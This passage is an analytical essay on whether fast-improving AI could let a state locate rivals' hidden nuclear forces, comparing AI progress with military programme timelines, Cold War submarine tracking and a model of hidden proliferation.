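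These tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

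Weapons development includes work that can be checked quickly on a computer and work that needs physical tests. An agency with labelled pictures of launchers can immediately check whether new software recognises them, and a hacker can test an attack on a copy of a network. Pimpale points out that Anthropic's Mythos model can already find software vulnerabilities, which an attacker might use to delay or confuse a rival's warning systems. But interceptor designers need flight tests to learn whether their design works. AI is therefore likely to speed up image analysis and cyberattacks before it speeds up building satellites or submarines.

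### How long military changes take

The table compares military programmes with the current pace of AI. The last column shows how many times the length of tasks AI can complete would double during each programme if it doubled every 3.6 months. This only compares speeds, since nobody knows whether the trend will continue for even a few more years.

| Type of change | Example | Time | AI doublings |
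|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes | The United States corrected its Patriot software during the 1991 Gulf War | Weeks | Less than 1 |
| Netting and decoys | Pimpale's estimate, since no programme has public dates | Months | 1 to 3 |
| New bases and routines | Russia spread out its bombers in 2025, the year of Ukraine's drone attacks | Less than a year | Up to 3 |
| Satellites | President Trump ordered interceptors in orbit in January 2025, and the first demonstrations are due by 2028 | 3 to 4 years | 10 to 13 |
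| Faster targeting | The United States ordered a way to attack mobile missiles in 1985 and fielded quicker retargeting in the 1990s | At least 4 years | At least 13 |
| Tunnels and silos | China began digging silos in March 2020 and had loaded more than 100 by 2025 | About 5 years | About 17 |
| New missiles | The United States took up Midgetman in 1983 and cancelled it in 1992 | 9 years, never fielded | 30 |
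| New submarines | Britain began building its next class in 2016 and expects the first in the early 2030s | About 15 years | About 50 |

States can change software and routines as fast as AI improves, but anything that needs a factory, a shipyard or a large excavation takes far longer. The table exaggerates the difference somewhat, because several of these programmes were not urgent. Britain is replacing submarines that still work, and the United States dropped Midgetman partly because the Cold War was ending. A frightened government would move faster. But Pimpale, who expects AI to do nearly all the design work, estimates at least a year or two for new satellites and five to seven years for a new submarine.

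Launch on warning and delegated launch are among the quickest responses to adopt, but also among the most dangerous. Winter-Levy warns that driving mobile launchers faster, another quick response, also makes accidents more likely. If AI improves faster than governments can build alternatives, they may rely on these measures.

States trying to target mobile missiles have also been slow to adapt. In July 1985, soon after the Soviet Union began to deploy a new mobile missile, President Reagan ordered "on an urgent basis" a way to attack such weapons. The standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them. One project was a stealth drone that could loiter over Soviet territory and watch the launchers. The United States cancelled it when the Cold War ended, cancelled a smaller successor in 1998, and had a related drone in service by 2009, when the public learned of it.

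### How the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

That history comes from Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), which argues that the United States became much better at finding hidden nuclear weapons than most outside analysts believed. Its best example is the hunt for Soviet missile submarines.

Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so to threaten the United States, most of the submarines had to sail from bases in the western Soviet Union into the Atlantic between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with microphones on the seabed, which made use of a layer of ocean where sound can travel hundreds of miles. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. The waves bend back towards the depth where sound is slowest, which keeps them within the layer.

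The microphones gave only a rough position, so a quiet American submarine went to find the Soviet boat and followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. If the submarine lost contact, patrol aircraft helped find the boat again. American submarines followed so many Soviet boats so closely that they collided with them at least three times in 1970 alone.

The Soviet Union reduced this advantage in the 1970s with Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The Deltas did not have to pass the microphones, and Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. Their home waters were also too shallow for the layer that had carried the sound of earlier submarines.

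Long and Green say little about why Moscow took so long, but their account suggests two reasons. First, changing patrol routes would not have been enough, because submarines with short-range missiles were no use near home. To fully solve the problem, Moscow needed a new missile and a new submarine, which are among the slowest items in the table. Second, the Americans followed the submarines in secret, so Soviet commanders may not have known how exposed they were. They later learned more from a spy ring inside the US Navy. Winter-Levy adds that the Soviet Union was slow to change how it used its submarines and to make them quieter.

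The US Navy regained some of its advantage in the 1980s. It followed Delta submarines from the moment they left port, towed long lines of microphones behind ships near Soviet waters, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and do "something quite serious" to the Soviet submarine force at short notice.

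Officers may overrate their own success, and much of the evidence is still secret. Winter-Levy thinks the advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike, and Long and Green take no position on whether one would have worked. But the case shows that a superpower with plenty of money and engineers can leave part of its deterrent exposed for years.

### Gains a rival can't see

AI could create a similar window without any new ships or microphones if better software found launchers in images and signals that American agencies already have. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not know this had happened. They would have much more warning if the United States covered the seabed with sensors or launched thousands of interceptors.

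Long and Green write that finding mobile missiles takes a lot of patient observation. The hunter has to learn which roads can carry a launcher that weighs more than 100 tons, where its crew stops, and what the crew reports to headquarters. Collecting this information takes a long time, but an agency that has already stored years of images and radio traffic could run new software on them at once. The slowness of observation therefore may not protect the hider from a sudden breakthrough.

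A state can respond sooner to a rival's gains if it can see them. When the United States placed its THAAD missile-defence system in South Korea, China protested strongly. The United States said the system was there to stop North Korean missiles, but China feared it might also help the United States tell Chinese decoys from real warheads. Because China could see the system, it could complain and plan around it before any war.

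Software gives no such warning, so a rival must either wait for evidence and risk a long window of vulnerability, or prepare early against a capability that may not exist. In the formula, preparing early removes d, the time needed to notice the threat. A cautious government may start adding missiles well before the software works, so an invisible gain could lead to a faster build-up than a visible one. Horowitz argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as progress itself, affect the risks states take with AI and nuclear weapons.

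A state could also hide a new use for equipment that everyone can see. Pimpale suggests that the United States might secretly add radar to Starlink, a satellite internet network, or that China might do the same with its planned Qianfan network. Neither country is known to be doing this. But the possibility gives each country reason to suspect any large network the other launches, which would make it harder to know when a response is needed.

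### Pimpale's timetable

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to carry out a disarming strike. Finding submarines would take two to four years and missile defence three to five, and the country could work on both at once. The estimate assumes a world between 2032 and 2038. In 2026, when Pimpale made the estimate, the best models could do hour-long tasks with 80 percent reliability, and Pimpale expected them to handle tasks of several days by the early 2030s.

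AI has progressed much faster than that. GPT-6 Astra can already do week-long tasks, although METR's usual standard requires success only half the time. Even at 80 percent reliability, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take three eight-hour days requires fewer than five doublings in task length, or about 17 months at the current rate. On that trend, models in 2027 would reach the level Pimpale forecast for the early 2030s.

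However, the two to five years begin when one country has a sufficient lead, and faster progress doesn't necessarily create one. Pimpale says the United States is seven months ahead of China. At the current rate, that is almost two doublings, so American models would handle tasks nearly four times as long as Chinese ones. But if the United States needs three years to build its satellites and interceptors, for most of that time China would have AI as good as what the United States had at the start, and could use it to design countermeasures before the American system was ready.

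The US lead over China might grow if AI speeds up AI research. Newsroom America reports that a METR study published in November found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If China could not get a similar boost, a seven-month lead might grow to several years. If Chinese companies got the same boost slightly later, both countries would speed up and the gap in months might shrink.

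Building and testing are a firmer limit. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI can speed up a share p of a programme by a factor f, and the programme would otherwise take time T, the new time is:

T × (1 − p + p/f)

Suppose design and software take up 60 percent of a five-year programme. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the programme takes 2.3 years. Even if AI does it instantly, building and testing still take two years.

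In 2028, the United States plans to launch the first satellite in a new radar network for tracking moving vehicles and to demonstrate its orbital interceptors. If the United States gained a sufficient AI lead today, Pimpale's range would run from late 2028 to late 2031. The early date is hard to believe because the first satellites would barely have reached orbit. Meeting the later date would still require the United States to build faster than it has in any of the large programmes in the table.

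### Whether a leader would trust the system

Even a finished system would be hard to use, because its first full test would be a nuclear war. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's weapons as certain. Acting on the report would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when no other country had nuclear weapons.

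These doubts make a disarming strike less likely, but they do less to slow an arms race. A Chinese planner can't assume every future American president will be cautious, and might reasonably ask why the United States would spend so much on finding Chinese missiles if it didn't intend to attack them. Pimpale expects major powers to enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times once they believe such systems are coming, before anyone has finished building one.

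Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own networks and improve their decoys. Winter-Levy stresses that defenders don't need the best models, because netting and faster trucks require little technology. In 1991 Iraq sent orders to its mobile missile crews by landline and courier, which gave American eavesdroppers little to intercept. This method would suit a nuclear force less well, because orders would arrive slowly and an attack might cut the lines.

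The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that such measures only delay the threat, and that the delay helps only states with strong AI. It predicts that China will keep up with the United States, while Russia, which has almost no AI industry, will gradually fall behind. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome. Pimpale similarly expects the leading state to defeat simple measures one by one, until the state hiding its launchers has to move them into long sealed tunnels, which cost far more than trucks and netting.

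This is the strongest reason to expect an uneven race, but it may not matter for a long time. Each improvement in an attacker's ability to hunt Russia's weapons has to work against nearly all of them at once, because Russia needs only one missile submarine to escape. The argument is more convincing for Pakistan or North Korea, which have small forces and no proven missile submarines at sea.

### Hiding a new nuclear programme

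A similar race could affect how many states have nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a contest between states secretly trying to build a bomb and the inspectors and intelligence agencies trying to catch them. AI could help these states replace scarce experts, and 3D printing could let them make parts they would otherwise have to import.

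The model starts with a score of 20 for the ability to hide a programme and 50 for the ability to detect one. Hiding improves smoothly towards a maximum of 120, because companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons. Detection improves in jumps, which in the past often followed a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Detection normally gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. A crash programme to improve detection instead adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and makes each point of advantage count for more.

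The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. The dates on which hiding overtakes detection follow from the model's equations.

| Time for hiding ability to double at first | Hiding overtakes detection | Chance of an undetected programme | Overtakes despite crash programme | Chance with crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | After 6.3 years | 16% | Not within ten years | Less than 1% |
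| About 2 years | After 4.4 years | 23% | After 7.2 years | 12% |
| About 7 months | After 13 months | 33% | After 17 months | 32% |

The crash programme almost eliminates the risk if hiding improves slowly, but if hiding improves very fast, the programme delays the crossover by only four months and hardly changes the risk. Allison and Herzog find that when hiding improves quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does.

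The scores are invented, and Allison and Herzog present the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. The first version assumes about one secret attempt every 20 years however easy hiding becomes, which caps the ten-year risk at about 36 percent. If attempts in the model become up to four times as frequent once hiding is much easier, the risk in the fastest case rises to 76 percent, or 59 percent with the crash programme. The model also leaves out alliances and rivalries, which may affect a state's decision to seek a bomb more than its chance of being caught does.

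In this model, AI helps the hider and slow institutions hold back the seeker. But in a race between nuclear-armed states, the seeker may gain first from better software, while the hider waits for tunnels and submarines to be built. Fast progress in AI therefore favours whichever side can use new software immediately over the side that first has to get approval, find the money and build something.
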